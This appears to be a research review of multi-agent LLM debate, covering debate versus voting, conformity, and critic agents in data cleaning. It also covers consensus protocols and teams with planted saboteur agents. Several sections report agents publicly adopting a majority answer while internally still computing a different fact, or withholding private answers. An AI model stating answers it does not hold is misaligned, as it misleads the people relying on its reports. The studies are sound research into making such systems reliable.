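Debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard compared with a single answer. Revision without peers, followed by a vote, also more than doubled it, so the gain did not come from the peers. Revision without peers scored higher than debate in all six comparisons, although Llama's differences could be due to chance. On the MMLU questions, Qwen scored six points lower with debate than with revision without peers, but when the researchers made the answers more random, debate scored 61.7% and revision without peers 60.0%.

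Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revision without peers, mostly because every agent had to read the output of nine others. On GSM-Hard, Qwen used 18,240 tokens per problem with debate and 5,396 with revision alone. On the MMLU questions, a single Qwen agent allowed a longer answer scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, while the debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. On GSM-Hard, however, the longer answer brought Qwen to only 43.5%, well below the debate.

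### Conformity, disruption and lost votes

*The Cost of Consensus* attributes debate's failures to conformity, disruption by peers' reasoning, and votes that discard a right answer that at least one agent had. The next table gives a measure of each. "Matches the majority" is how often an agent's final answer matched its peers' most common answer in the previous round. "Right answer outvoted" is the share of problems on which at least one agent ended with the right answer but the team did not choose it.

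| Benchmark and model | Matches the majority | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right answer outvoted, debate | Right answer outvoted, no peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 73.4% | 6.9% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 9.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 26.5% | 70.0% | 10.7% | 32.3% | 18.7% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 58.4% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 9.3% | 13.7% |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen | 85.5% | 12.9% | 18.9% | 13.7% | 21.0% |
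| Hard MMLU, Ministral | 80.5% | 14.8% | 17.7% | 19.0% | 22.7% |
| Hard MMLU, Llama | 70.2% | 21.4% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 41.7% |

The conformity figures make peer influence look stronger than it is. On the MMLU questions, Qwen's agents already agreed with one another 87.2% of the time before debate, so many of the 85.5% that "matched the majority" had probably held that answer from the start. A better sign of peer influence is that agreement ended at 90.1% after debate but only 81.7% when the agents revised alone. For Llama, the figures were 79.6% and 64.0%. Debate brought these teams closer together without making them more accurate. Even when each Qwen agent saw only two others on GSM-Hard, it matched the majority 69.4% of the time, not much less than with nine.

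Disruption is clearest for Ministral on GSM-Hard. In the last round of debate, agents with a right answer abandoned it 70.0% of the time, and they rarely switched to the majority's answer. Agreement within the team was lower than without peers. Reading about unrelated problems also hurt Ministral, so some of the damage probably came simply from having other text in the prompt. Token limits do not explain the damage, because the scoring program could read more than 99% of the answers on this benchmark.

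In 100 cases, Ministral solved a GSM-Hard problem by revising alone but failed in debate. At least one agent started the debate with the right answer in 96 of these cases. A majority did in 56, so a vote before the discussion would have solved those.

The evidence that debate makes votes discard right answers is weak. In five of the six rows, right answers lost the vote more often when the agents had no peers. This is partly because varied answers often include the right one by chance. If ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, but no vote could reliably pick out that answer. The exception is Ministral on GSM-Hard, where the disruption had already left few agents with the right answer. Debate often reduces these losses by removing minority answers, including right ones, which doesn't improve accuracy.

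### Giving in without being persuaded

An agent that gives way may have been persuaded, or it may have changed only its stated answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for this difference inside four open models, using questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must identify the country as Spain before it can answer Madrid.

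The agent first answered alone. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, and the agent answered again. The researchers kept only questions that the agent had answered correctly at first. The peers gave no reasons, so the agent could not have been persuaded by an argument, which makes this a much cleaner test of conformity than an ordinary debate.

Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers on 8% of the questions, Gemma 4 E4B on 25%, the larger Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Llama's rate may be partly due to its prompt, which presented the peers' statements as a message from the user. A single peer rarely changed any model's answer.

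Ni and Zou looked for the unstated fact with a "Jacobian lens", which translates the activity in a model's inner layers into words the model is close to producing. Their score is how often the fact ranked among the top 100 of the model's more than 100,000 possible tokens, minus how often an unrelated fact of the same kind did. A score of 0 means no detectable trace, and 1 is the maximum. For agents that had yielded, the score just as they gave their peers' answer was 0.85 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 in Gemma, 0.22 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.03 in Llama.

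But the agent's first answer was still in its prompt, and the agent could infer Spain from "Madrid". So the researchers repeated the test with that answer hidden. Agents that gave in scored between 0.25 and 0.43 in all four models, including Llama. A model can therefore work out the intermediate fact from the question alone, even when it states an answer that doesn't fit that fact.

Hiding an agent's own first answer also changed how often it gave in. The rate rose from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 39% to 73% for Qwen3.6-27B, but fell from 90% to 71% for Llama. Removing agents' own earlier answers from the prompt to save tokens could therefore make some models much easier to sway.

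None of this shows that the agent still believes its first answer. Ni and Zou call such agents silent dissenters, but they detect a fact the model has computed, and a model might compute "Spain" and still accept "Rome". A low score doesn't prove that an agent was persuaded, either. When a coordinator ordered agents to report a given answer, without anyone trying to convince them, the score dropped to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and almost to zero in the other models.

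Some evidence suggests that the fact remains usable. Artificially strengthening its signal inside Qwen3.5-4B made the original answer the most likely next output in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when an unrelated fact was strengthened. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.6-27B, at 19% against 9%, and absent in Gemma and Llama. The researchers chose the best strength after seeing the results, so these figures are probably a little high.

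Ni and Zou tested whether a program could get more accurate results by reading the agents' hidden answers and counting those instead of the stated ones. They used unscripted debates among three copies of each model. After the first exchange, the hidden answers were no more accurate than the stated ones for any model. For Qwen3.5-4B, a vote on the stated answers was right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for a vote on the hidden ones.

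### When withheld dissent tips a team

Conformity alone would predict that discussion always hurts a team that starts out wrong, but some teams do recover. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, propose a model that allows for both outcomes. Each agent has a private answer and a public one, and its peers see only the public one. The model has four behaviours:

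- **Withholding.** An agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, with probability c.
- **Internalising.** An agent that has withheld its answer then adopts the majority's answer privately too, with probability a.
- **Reconsidering.** An agent that states its own answer may reconsider it. The probability is ρ when all its peers disagree, and proportionally lower when fewer do.
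- **Correcting.** An agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability r.

In the online shop, the data reviewer would be withholding if it approved deleting the column while still suspecting that the invoicing job needs it.

Now suppose that almost everyone on a team is wrong and only a few agents privately hold the right answer. If one of them withholds it, the team learns nothing, and the agent may lose the answer itself. This costs the right side c × a on average. If the agent speaks up, its dissent can lead others to the right answer, at a rate of ρr, though the agent may also talk itself out of it, at a rate of ρ(1 − r). The difference is the net correction rate, γ = ρ(2r − 1). The right minority grows if the gains from speaking exceed the losses from silence:

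(1 − c) × γ > c × a

Solving for c gives the highest withholding rate at which a team can still recover:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, if ρ = 1, r = 0.8 and a = 0.5, then γ = 0.6 and c* is about 0.55. If agents withhold 30% of the time, the gain is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the loss is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the right answer spreads. If they withhold 70% of the time, the gain is 0.18 and the loss is 0.35, so the right answer dies out.

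Above the threshold, the result depends on how many agents are right at first. If enough are, conformity moves the others towards the right answer; otherwise it moves everyone towards a false consensus. The same agents with the same habits can therefore improve on easy questions and get worse on hard ones. Unlike in the counting model of Choi and colleagues, reconsidering can favour the truth here. If reconsidering is no better than a coin toss (r = 0.5), γ is zero and a team that starts out wrong cannot recover, even when everyone speaks openly.

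### Estimating the rates from real discussions

To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues recorded each agent's public answer in every round and asked for its private answer in a separate call, telling it that nobody else would see the reply. They counted an opportunity to dissent whenever an agent's previous private answer differed from the visible majority. The withholding rate is the share of these opportunities in which the agent publicly sided with the majority. Among the cases where it did so, the internalisation rate is the share in which its new private answer had moved as well. Net correction is the rate of private changes from wrong to right minus the rate from right to wrong, adjusted for how much disagreement the agent saw. They used a statistical model to estimate a range of plausible values for each rate.

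This measure of "withholding" also counts agents that honestly change their minds after reading new evidence, since they too end up siding with the majority against their earlier private answers. In models that reason before answering, the shared evidence and the agent's new private answer both favoured the majority in most of the rounds counted as withholding. A real gap between public and private answers appeared mainly in GPT-4o-mini and in agents told to value agreement.

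In the main experiment, which used nine models, five agents decided which of two candidates to hire. A shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, while the agents' private notes, taken together, favoured the stronger one. In each of three rounds, an agent made a public recommendation and could share one of its notes. More votes from uninformed agents would not have helped, unlike on an exam question.

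The researchers told some teams to answer honestly even if it meant contradicting everyone, told others that the team valued agreement, and gave the rest neither instruction. Agents withheld least when told to be honest and most when told that the team valued agreement. The further a team's withholding rate rose above its own threshold, the less discussion improved on the initial vote. Reasoning models withheld less than the others but still stayed above their thresholds under every instruction, because they internalised the majority's answer so readily.

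Turning reasoning off, or to its lowest setting for Gemini 3.8 Flash, increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested this way. It did not consistently change how often they withheld dissent. The models became no more inclined to internalise the majority's answer, and in some cases less, and they corrected wrong answers more often. The hiring task only required counting findings, and most real decisions need more thought, so this result is not a good reason to switch off reasoning in general.

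A further test with four models directly controlled whether agents withheld their private answers. When the program replaced every public answer with the visible majority's, the gain from discussion almost vanished. When it published every agent's private answer instead, only GPT-4o-mini gained more than before. The other three, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public as in private, so telling newer models like these to speak up may achieve little.

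The theory held up less well on other benchmarks. The pattern did appear again on HiddenBench, another set of puzzles with divided clues, and on a medical diagnosis benchmark. But on a version of MuSiQue that split the documents among the agents, net correction was negative for every model, so the theory predicted that no team would recover from a wrong start. Discussion still raised accuracy. In general, the theory underestimated how often teams recovered because it tracks only the agents' answers, not the evidence they share.

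On the hiring task, reasoning models tended to share notes that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the better candidate. GPT-4o-mini made worse use of the notes it saw, but its teams more often shared enough of them to identify the better candidate, and it gained more from discussion than the stronger models did.

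## Under what conditions does debate help?

Debate works best when one agent can check another's work against evidence and the errors it finds are easy to fix. It also needs a good answer to build on and agents that don't all make the same mistakes. The clearest positive result comes from data cleaning, where adding a second agent more than doubled a single agent's score and voting added nothing.

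### A critic for faulty tables

In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the faulty cells in 100 tables of public data with planted errors, such as typos and missing values. One agent, the generator, listed the cells it considered faulty. Another, the critic, checked the list against the table and challenged entries, and the generator then revised its list. They did this for up to three rounds. This is closer to a code review than to the exam debates described so far, in which every agent had the same job.

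The researchers scored the lists by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cells that are really faulty) with recall (the share of faulty cells that the agent flags). F1 is high only if both are high. These are the results for Claude 4 Sonnet:

| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall | Tokens per table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.191 | 0.279 | 0.172 | 4,539 |
| Vote over three answers | 0.178 | 0.291 | 0.149 | 7,485 |
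| Vote over five answers | 0.176 | 0.268 | 0.158 | 12,519 |
| Debate | 0.465 | 0.685 | 0.441 | 28,558 |

Voting failed because the independent answers mostly missed the same cells, and when only one answer caught an error, the other four outvoted it. Debate used more than twice as many tokens as the larger vote, so the comparison does not control for token use. But going from three answers to five did not raise the score, so a still larger vote would probably not have matched debate's score.

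Parmar and colleagues attribute the gain to the critic removing false alarms. That can explain the higher precision but not the higher recall, because removing false alarms doesn't find missed errors. The exchange must also have helped the generator find faulty cells it had overlooked.

The gain was smaller for other models. F1 rose from 0.150 to 0.226 with Qwen3 235B and from 0.145 to 0.219 with DeepSeek R1. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, debate scored 0.388, only slightly above the 0.374 that a single agent scored with stricter formatting instructions. Without those instructions, the single agent had scored 0.078, with zeros on 87 of the 100 tables because the program could not read its output. On 15 tables with at least 10,000 rows, Claude's gain shrank from 27 points to 10.

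### When the critic does harm

The same set-up did worse when the agents had to write a cleaning plan, a sequence of operations that turns a messy table into a usable one. The main measure was the share of operations that targeted existing columns. Debate lowered it from 91.2% to 78.5% for Qwen, from 80.0% to 64.5% for DeepSeek and from 79.6% to 66.7% for Gemini. Claude's score barely changed. Debate also lowered Claude's accuracy at filling in missing values from 76% to 64%. None of these drops was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but the changes were mostly in the same direction.

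Transcripts of Claude's debates suggest why. The critic raised 23.5 points per task on average, and the generator agreed with 95.3% of them. About half of the operations the generator added in response addressed problems that did not exist.

From this, Parmar and colleagues derive a condition for when a critic helps. Let G be the share of outputs that the generator gets right alone, V the share that the critic judges correctly, and R the chance that the generator fixes an error once the critic has found it. Debate helps if it rescues more wrong outputs than it ruins right ones:

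(1 − G) × V × R > G × (1 − V)

Suppose the generator is right 20% of the time, the critic is right 70% of the time, and every error the critic finds gets fixed. Debate then corrects 0.8 × 0.7 × 1 = 56% of the outputs and makes 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% wrong that were right. For a cleaning plan, realistic values might be a generator that is right 80% of the time, a critic that is right 50% of the time, and repairs that succeed 20% of the time. Debate then corrects 2% of the outputs and makes 40% wrong that were right. The 6% and 40% figures assume that the generator always changes a correct output when the critic mistakenly objects, which is nearly true of Claude here but not of every model.

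Parmar and colleagues restate the condition as three tests for designers who don't want to estimate probabilities. They recommend debate only if a single agent has room to improve, meaning it is right less than about 90% of the time; the critic can check each output against the source data; and the fix is obvious once the critic has found an error.

They report that the condition predicts the direction of the effect for all nine kinds of task they studied, but this is weaker support than it sounds because they rated the critic's accuracy only as "high" or "low", judging by the nature of the task. In matching duplicate records, for example, the single agent was already right 98% of the time, so the critic would have to be right even more often to help, and a rating of "high" doesn't establish that. They also checked the condition against 19 published comparisons, including the early gains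 that Du and colleagues measured against a single agent. The condition is therefore a guide to when a critic improves on one agent, but it doesn't show whether a vote would have done as well.

### A theorem in favour of debate

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that debate can beat a majority vote. The proof assumes that each answer rests on a "concept", a way of understanding the question. In the online shop, one agent may understand the tax-number column as leftover data and another as input for a different system.

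The theorem assumes that there is one true concept and that no agent rules it out beforehand. The question must fit this concept better than any other, and agents must answer more accurately under it than under any other. Given a concept, the agents' responses must be independent of one another. At least one first response must also fit the true concept better than any other concept.

An agent that reads its peers' responses then updates its belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying its prior odds by how much likelier each response is under one concept than under the other. Suppose an agent in the shop considers both concepts equally likely. The objection about the invoicing job is six times as likely from someone who understands the column correctly, and each of the two approvals is twice as likely under the wrong concept. The odds in favour of the right concept become 6 / (2 × 2) = 1.5, a probability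 of 60%. The objection outweighs the two approvals because it is more informative, whereas a plain count of answers would favour the wrong concept.

However, the proof has two gaps. One is the claim that a round with at least one such good response always leads to better answers than a round with none. If the objection is only three times as likely under the right concept as under the wrong one, the odds are 3/4 and the right concept's probability falls to 43%, lower than the 50% it would have had after three responses that fit both concepts equally well.

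The other gap in the proof is its claim that the first vote is barely more accurate than the average agent and that the difference becomes negligible with many agents. If agents are independent and each right 60% of the time, the difference grows as agents are added, and a majority vote of 25 is right 84.6% of the time. Debate could raise the average agent's accuracy from 60% to 65%, as the proof requires, and still be less accurate than the first vote.

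Even if the proof were sound, it would not contradict Choi and colleagues' finding that debate is neutral on average. Their agents only count answers, while the agents in the proof weigh how informative each response is. The theorem also covers only debates that begin with a good response, and debate can help in those cases while staying neutral on average overall.

Hu and colleagues found mixed results. Seven agents made judgments, such as which of two replies was better, and debated them for up to ten rounds. Debate beat a vote over the seven first answers in 15 of 22 comparisons. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate did better in all six comparisons, including a rise from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which reply follows an instruction. With Llama 3.1 8B, debate scored 74.0% on a set of sports questions, while the vote scored 81.8%. Many of the differences are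 within the margin of error, and debate used up to eleven times as many answers as the vote.

### A right answer to start from

If no agent starts with the right answer, the agents have to find it during the discussion. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a right answer more likely to be present at the start. They drew ten answers from a model and opened the debate with a set of five that included as many different answers as possible. The share of questions with at least one right opening answer rose from 79.2% to 91.0% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.2% to 90.3% with Llama 3.1 8B.

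Final accuracy rose much less. The table gives averages over the paper's six benchmarks, with five agents in each debate:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate from varied answers, trained without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Debate from varied answers, trained with confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

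Starting from varied answers improved debate by several points, but left it only about one point better than a vote. One likely reason is that choosing five varied answers from ten can discard right answers and keep wrong ones. If seven of the ten are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the five chosen may include all three wrong answers and only two right ones, even though a vote over all ten would have been correct. Zhu and colleagues also find that the variety of first answers in ordinary debates hardly predicts how much debate helps, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.02.

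### Different models, different information

Different models seem likely to make different mistakes, and Ferreira and colleagues found that mixing them helps teams recover. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of initial majorities that were wrong, compared with 42.9% for teams that used a single model. But in their budget-matched test, a vote among the same mix of models was usually at least as accurate as the debate.

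Mixing models doesn't reliably help, because a mixed team also includes weaker models. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed teams of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly scored between the worst and the best single-model teams. In *The Cost of Consensus*, mixed teams scored below the best single-model team in six of eight comparisons. One exception was a team of Llama and Ministral agents on GSM-Hard, which scored 62.0% with debate, more than 20 percentage points above debates among agents of either model alone.

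Changing the prompts of a single model helps less. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026), at least one of three Gemma 3 12B agents gave a right first answer on 70.0% of questions when the agents had different instructions and levels of randomness, compared with 67.8% when they were uniform. Ferreira and colleagues found that three nearly identical personas lowered debate accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy fell less with very different personas.

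Agents have a better reason to talk when they hold different information, as in the hiring experiments of Mansuri and colleagues, where each agent had its own private notes. That does not justify hiding information from agents to create variety. When Parmar and colleagues split the data in their cleaning task, plan quality fell by 6 points, though the drop could be due to chance.

### Confidence that tracks accuracy

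Agents could also learn more from each other if they knew how far to trust each answer. Zhu and colleagues had agents rate their confidence in every answer from 0 to 10. They first trained the agents by rewarding right answers, high scores for right answers and low scores for wrong ones. This makes the scores better **calibrated**, meaning that they more closely match how often the agent is right.

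The earlier counting example shows why this could work. An agent with counts of 3 and 2 reads one peer that is right with probability 0.6. Suppose a right answer typically comes with enough confidence to add 1.5 to its count, and a wrong answer adds only 0.5. The agent's expected belief is then:

0.6 × 4.5/6.5 + 0.4 × 3/5.5 ≈ 0.63

Debate now improves the average belief from 0.60 to 0.63. If wrong answers came with the higher confidence, the same calculation would give 0.57, so badly calibrated confidence is worse than none.

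Agents trained with confidence scores outperformed agents trained only to pick the best answer, by about two points for Qwen and one for Llama. This is the fairest estimate of what confidence adds, because the larger lead over the vote also reflects training that the voting agents didn't have. The trained agents also improved on two benchmarks that were not part of the training, so they had not merely learned the test material.

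### Errors that are easy to recognise

Parmar and colleagues also tested debate on repairing faulty table cells. Like the tasks on which debate did harm, this one requires the agent to write new values, but the critic can easily check each repair against the rest of the table. Debate raised F1 from 0.206 to 0.467.

The researchers made data-cleaning plans easier to check by letting the critic run code on the data. The generator accepted only objections that cited specific evidence. With Claude, 81.4% of operations were valid when one agent worked alone, 74.3% when a critic could only read and write text, and 86.7% when the critic could run code and the evidence rule applied. A single agent that used the same code tool to check its own work scored 80.1%.

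Parmar and colleagues conclude that a separate critic is essential. The evidence rule seems to matter just as much, because a critic with code but without that rule scored only 81.7%, about the same as a single agent.

A check must also suit the task. One critic's checklist included whether a proposed value already appeared in the table. That check is sensible for finding typos, but a missing value is by definition absent from the table, and the critic rejected 66.3% of the valid values proposed for missing entries.

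Some models are also better than others at recognising a good correction. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares models' judgements before and after a debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change, so capable models don't always improve.

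### Debating only when it is likely to pay

If debate helps on some cases and hurts on others, a system can try to use it only where it helps. *HCP-MAD* (2026) uses disagreement to decide when to debate. Two agents answer, and the system accepts their answer if they agree. If they differ, they debate, and more agents vote if the debate stalls. This takes little computation, but if both agents make the same mistake, the system accepts it without debate.

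*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one agent's uncertainty to decide whether to debate. A leader answers alone, and a program measures its confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words or digits of its final answer. If confidence is high enough, the answer stands. Otherwise, a "devil's advocate" attacks the solution and the leader revises it. If confidence is still too low, a helper offers hints, and then an expert does. These agents are not allowed to give the answer themselves.

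The researchers compared this method with a vote over seven answers and with a debate among three agents over two rounds, on 500 hard math problems:

| Model | One agent | Vote | Debate | Confidence-guided debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy | 80.0% | 86.4% | 74.8% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, tokens per problem | 700 | 5,200 | 11,800 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy | 73.0% | 73.8% | 73.8% | 74.2% |
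| GPT-4.1-mini, tokens per problem | 1,000 | 7,300 | 16,100 | 1,800 |

The method beats the vote by four problems with Gemini and two with GPT-4.1-mini, which is effectively a tie. With Gemini, however, it uses about four-fifths fewer tokens than the vote. Yoa and colleagues don't test the obvious alternative of drawing more independent answers when the leader is unsure and taking a vote, which might use just as few tokens.

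The threshold for being "unsure" affects how many tokens the system uses. With GPT-4.1-mini, between 21% and 43% of the problems went to discussion depending on the threshold, while accuracy stayed between 74.1% and 75.1%. A weaker model is unsure more often, so with Llama 3 8B the system used almost five times as many tokens as a single agent.

The method also misses confident errors. Across the two models in the table, only 85.5% of answers in the highest confidence band were right, so about one in seven was wrong and would usually get no discussion. Yoa and colleagues accept this because agents built from the same model often share the leader's weaknesses and would agree with its wrong answer.

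### When the minority should win

A system can also run a debate on every case and decide afterwards whether to trust the majority. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 benchmark questions for two rounds. The agents ended up split two to one on 686 of them. The minority was right in 175 of these splits (25.5%), so always siding with it would have given the wrong answer in the other 511.

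He and colleagues trained a small statistical model, built from decision trees, to estimate the chance that the minority is right. It uses 22 features of each debate, such as how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the minority kept its position, and whether anyone switched sides without giving a reason. Eight of the features come from GPT-4o, which assesses the quality of the arguments without seeing the right answer. The system overturns the majority only if the estimated chance exceeds a threshold.

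It overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, for a net gain of 30 questions that raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.0%. When GPT-4o read the debates and chose the winner itself, it correctly sided with the minority 70 times but wrongly overruled the majority 94 times, and accuracy fell 1.4 points below the original 74.3%. Judging when to overrule a majority is evidently harder than finding a plausible argument for doing so.

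The reported gain is also somewhat inflated. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they scored, and the best single threshold gained only 1.1 points. They compare the system with a vote taken after the debate, so it may partly be correcting errors that the debate introduced. The system needs nine answers from the three agents for each question, a further assessment by GPT-4o for each split, and past debates with known answers to train the model. A vote over nine independent answers would be simpler, but the paper does not report one.

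### A test on 100 past cases

None of these results can tell a designer whether debate will help with database changes or insurance claims. A small test on past decisions with known outcomes can give a first indication:

1. Collect 100 cases that the team did not use to write the prompts. For a review task, include plenty of faulty proposals, because a random sample with a 10% fault rate contains only about ten.
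2. Run every case through a single agent, a vote that may use as many tokens as the debate, one agent that checks its own work with the same tools, and a debate with one exchange.
3. Record the first answers, the final answers, the tokens and the time. For each objection, note whether it was correct and whether it changed the outcome.
4. Count the cases that debate got right and the vote got wrong, and the cases where the reverse happened. Ignore the rest, since they can't separate the two methods.

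Suppose that in a test of 100 cases, debate corrects 8 of the vote's mistakes and spoils 4 of its right answers. Debate scores four points higher, but if each of those 12 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time. With 14 corrected and 4 spoiled, the figure is about 3%, which is reasonable evidence that debate helps. A test of this size can therefore detect a gain as large as the one in data cleaning, but not the differences of one or two points in most exam studies.

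For reviews, the designer should count missed faults and false objections separately, because one may do far more harm than the other. The designer should also weigh the gain in accuracy against the extra tokens debate uses. If debate uses 24,000 more tokens per case than the vote and gets ten more cases right out of 100, each additional right decision takes 240,000 tokens.

The designer can use the same records to judge whether selective debate would work, by checking how many of the corrected cases began with disagreement or low confidence and how many of the spoiled ones did. If a trigger looks promising, it needs testing on new cases, because a threshold chosen on these 100 will almost always look better on them than it does in use.

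## What happens when the agents must all agree?

A team that has to agree can fail by never reaching a decision or by agreeing on a wrong one. Experiments have produced many examples of both, and measures that prevent one can make the other more likely. Requiring every agent to agree has shown little benefit over requiring a majority, so a designer who chooses unanimity should have a good reason and a plan for when it fails.

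### Who decides that the agents agree?

Kaesberg and colleagues tested three-agent teams, so the majority rule and the supermajority rule (more than 66%) both required two agents to agree. The two rules behaved almost identically on MMLU, where about 80% of discussions ended in the first round under either rule, compared with 59.5% under unanimity.

A program can easily check whether two agents have both answered 595, but agreement between written reviews is harder to detect. Kaesberg and colleagues relied on the agents to say when they agreed, and the last agent then wrote up the final answer. A separate model can also judge whether the agents agree. Morandi, who uses a consensus score to decide when to end a debate, warns that agents can quickly agree on an answer that merely sounds confident. A better judge would also check whether the claim they agree on is defensible.

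### Deciding wrongly and never deciding

Computer scientists have studied agreement for decades because computers that hold copies of the same record, such as a bank balance, must agree on it even if some of them crash. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, list the three classical requirements:

- **Validity.** A working participant must have proposed the chosen value.
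- **Agreement.** No two working participants decide on different values.
- **Termination.** Every working participant eventually decides.

Validity and agreement are **safety** properties, which rule out invalid or conflicting decisions. Termination is a **liveness** property, which guarantees that the agents eventually decide. A useful system needs both kinds, because a system that never decides is still safe, and one that always accepts the first answer it receives is still live. Even with both, the decision may be wrong, because validity only requires that an agent proposed it.

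If up to f participants may lie or misbehave in any way, guaranteed agreement requires at least 3f + 1 participants in total, so a team needs four members to tolerate one saboteur. As Anand and Pappas point out in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), meeting this bound means that a suitable procedure exists, but language models may not follow it when a prompt asks them to agree.

### A game with nothing at stake

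*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents can agree when they have no reason to disagree. Each agent received a random number from 0 to 50, and the team had to settle on any one of these numbers. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the other proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

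Only 41.6% of 600 runs without saboteurs ended in valid agreement, meaning that all the agents held the same number and it was one of the starting numbers. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Across both models, it fell from 46.6% in teams of four to 33.3% in teams of sixteen. Most failures were timeouts, so the teams had far more trouble with liveness (reaching agreement at all) than with safety (avoiding invalid agreement).

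A simple program could solve this task after one exchange by having every agent adopt the lowest number. Instead of such a rule, the prompt contained an instruction to look at what most of the other agents were proposing, which helps little when sixteen agents start with mostly different numbers. When several outcomes are equally acceptable, a fixed tie-breaking rule is therefore much better than a discussion.

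Some prompts warned that saboteurs might be present, although there were none. Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs with this warning and 75.4% without it, and runs with the warning took about twice as long. One possible reason is that the agents had to vote to end the game, and a suspicious agent has more reason to wait.

When Berdoz and colleagues added real saboteurs to a team of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, even one made the success rate collapse. The honest agents still rarely settled on an invalid number, but they mostly failed to finish. The researchers tested one saboteur strategy and two models from one family, so stronger models may well do better.

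### Removing extreme values

Anand and Pappas tried a classical remedy on a similar game with 15 honest agents, all running the small Llama 3.2 3B. Before an agent saw the other proposals, a program removed the highest and lowest ones. For example, if the proposals were 2, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 and 49, it would remove 2 and 49 to guard against one saboteur. It would remove the two highest and two lowest to guard against two.

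With 15 honest agents, the classical bound allows for up to seven saboteurs. But without the filter, the team reached agreement in only one of ten trials with two saboteurs and three of ten with four. With the filter, it agreed in every trial with either number. With six saboteurs and no filter, the team failed in every trial, even when it had 20 or 30 rounds instead of 10.

The program doesn't need the exact number of saboteurs. When it removed six values from each end, teams with zero, two or four saboteurs always agreed. Without the filter, the team with no saboteurs agreed only 60% of the time, so part of the benefit probably comes from giving the agents a narrower range of choices.

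These saboteurs proposed values near the ends of the range, which the filter removes. A cleverer saboteur could avoid the filter by proposing values among the honest ones. The method also needs answers that a program can put in order, such as cost estimates or severity scores. It could not help the online shop decide whether to delete its column, because "approve" and "reject" have no extremes to remove.

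### Waiting for agreement to last

In most debates, agents can change their minds after they have agreed. Ruan and colleagues give the example of three agents that answer 17, 17 and 13 to a math problem. A majority rule would return 17. After the agents read one another's reasoning, their answers become 13, 17 and 13, so the majority now supports 13, the right answer.

The Aegean system therefore accepts an answer only if a set number of agents give it for a set number of consecutive rounds. By default, two of three agents must agree for two rounds, with a limit of five rounds in total. On GSM8K, accuracy was 85% when one round of agreement was enough and about 98% when the system required two, three or four. Time per problem rose steadily, from 4.8 seconds with one round to 9.7 with four, so two was the best choice. Part of the gain may come from the additional exchange between agents rather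 than from checking that their agreement lasts.

The researchers also tested five open models on very hard competition problems, varying how many had to agree. Accuracy was about 43% whether three, four or all five had to agree, but requiring all five took 26% longer than requiring three. This is some of the most direct evidence that unanimity adds delay without adding accuracy, though it covers only problems where every agent has the same information.

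Aegean saves time because it stops waiting for slow agents once enough others agree. With GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, it took 8.0 seconds per GSM8K problem, compared with 49.2 for a system that waited for every agent. Its accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of that system's on all four benchmarks.

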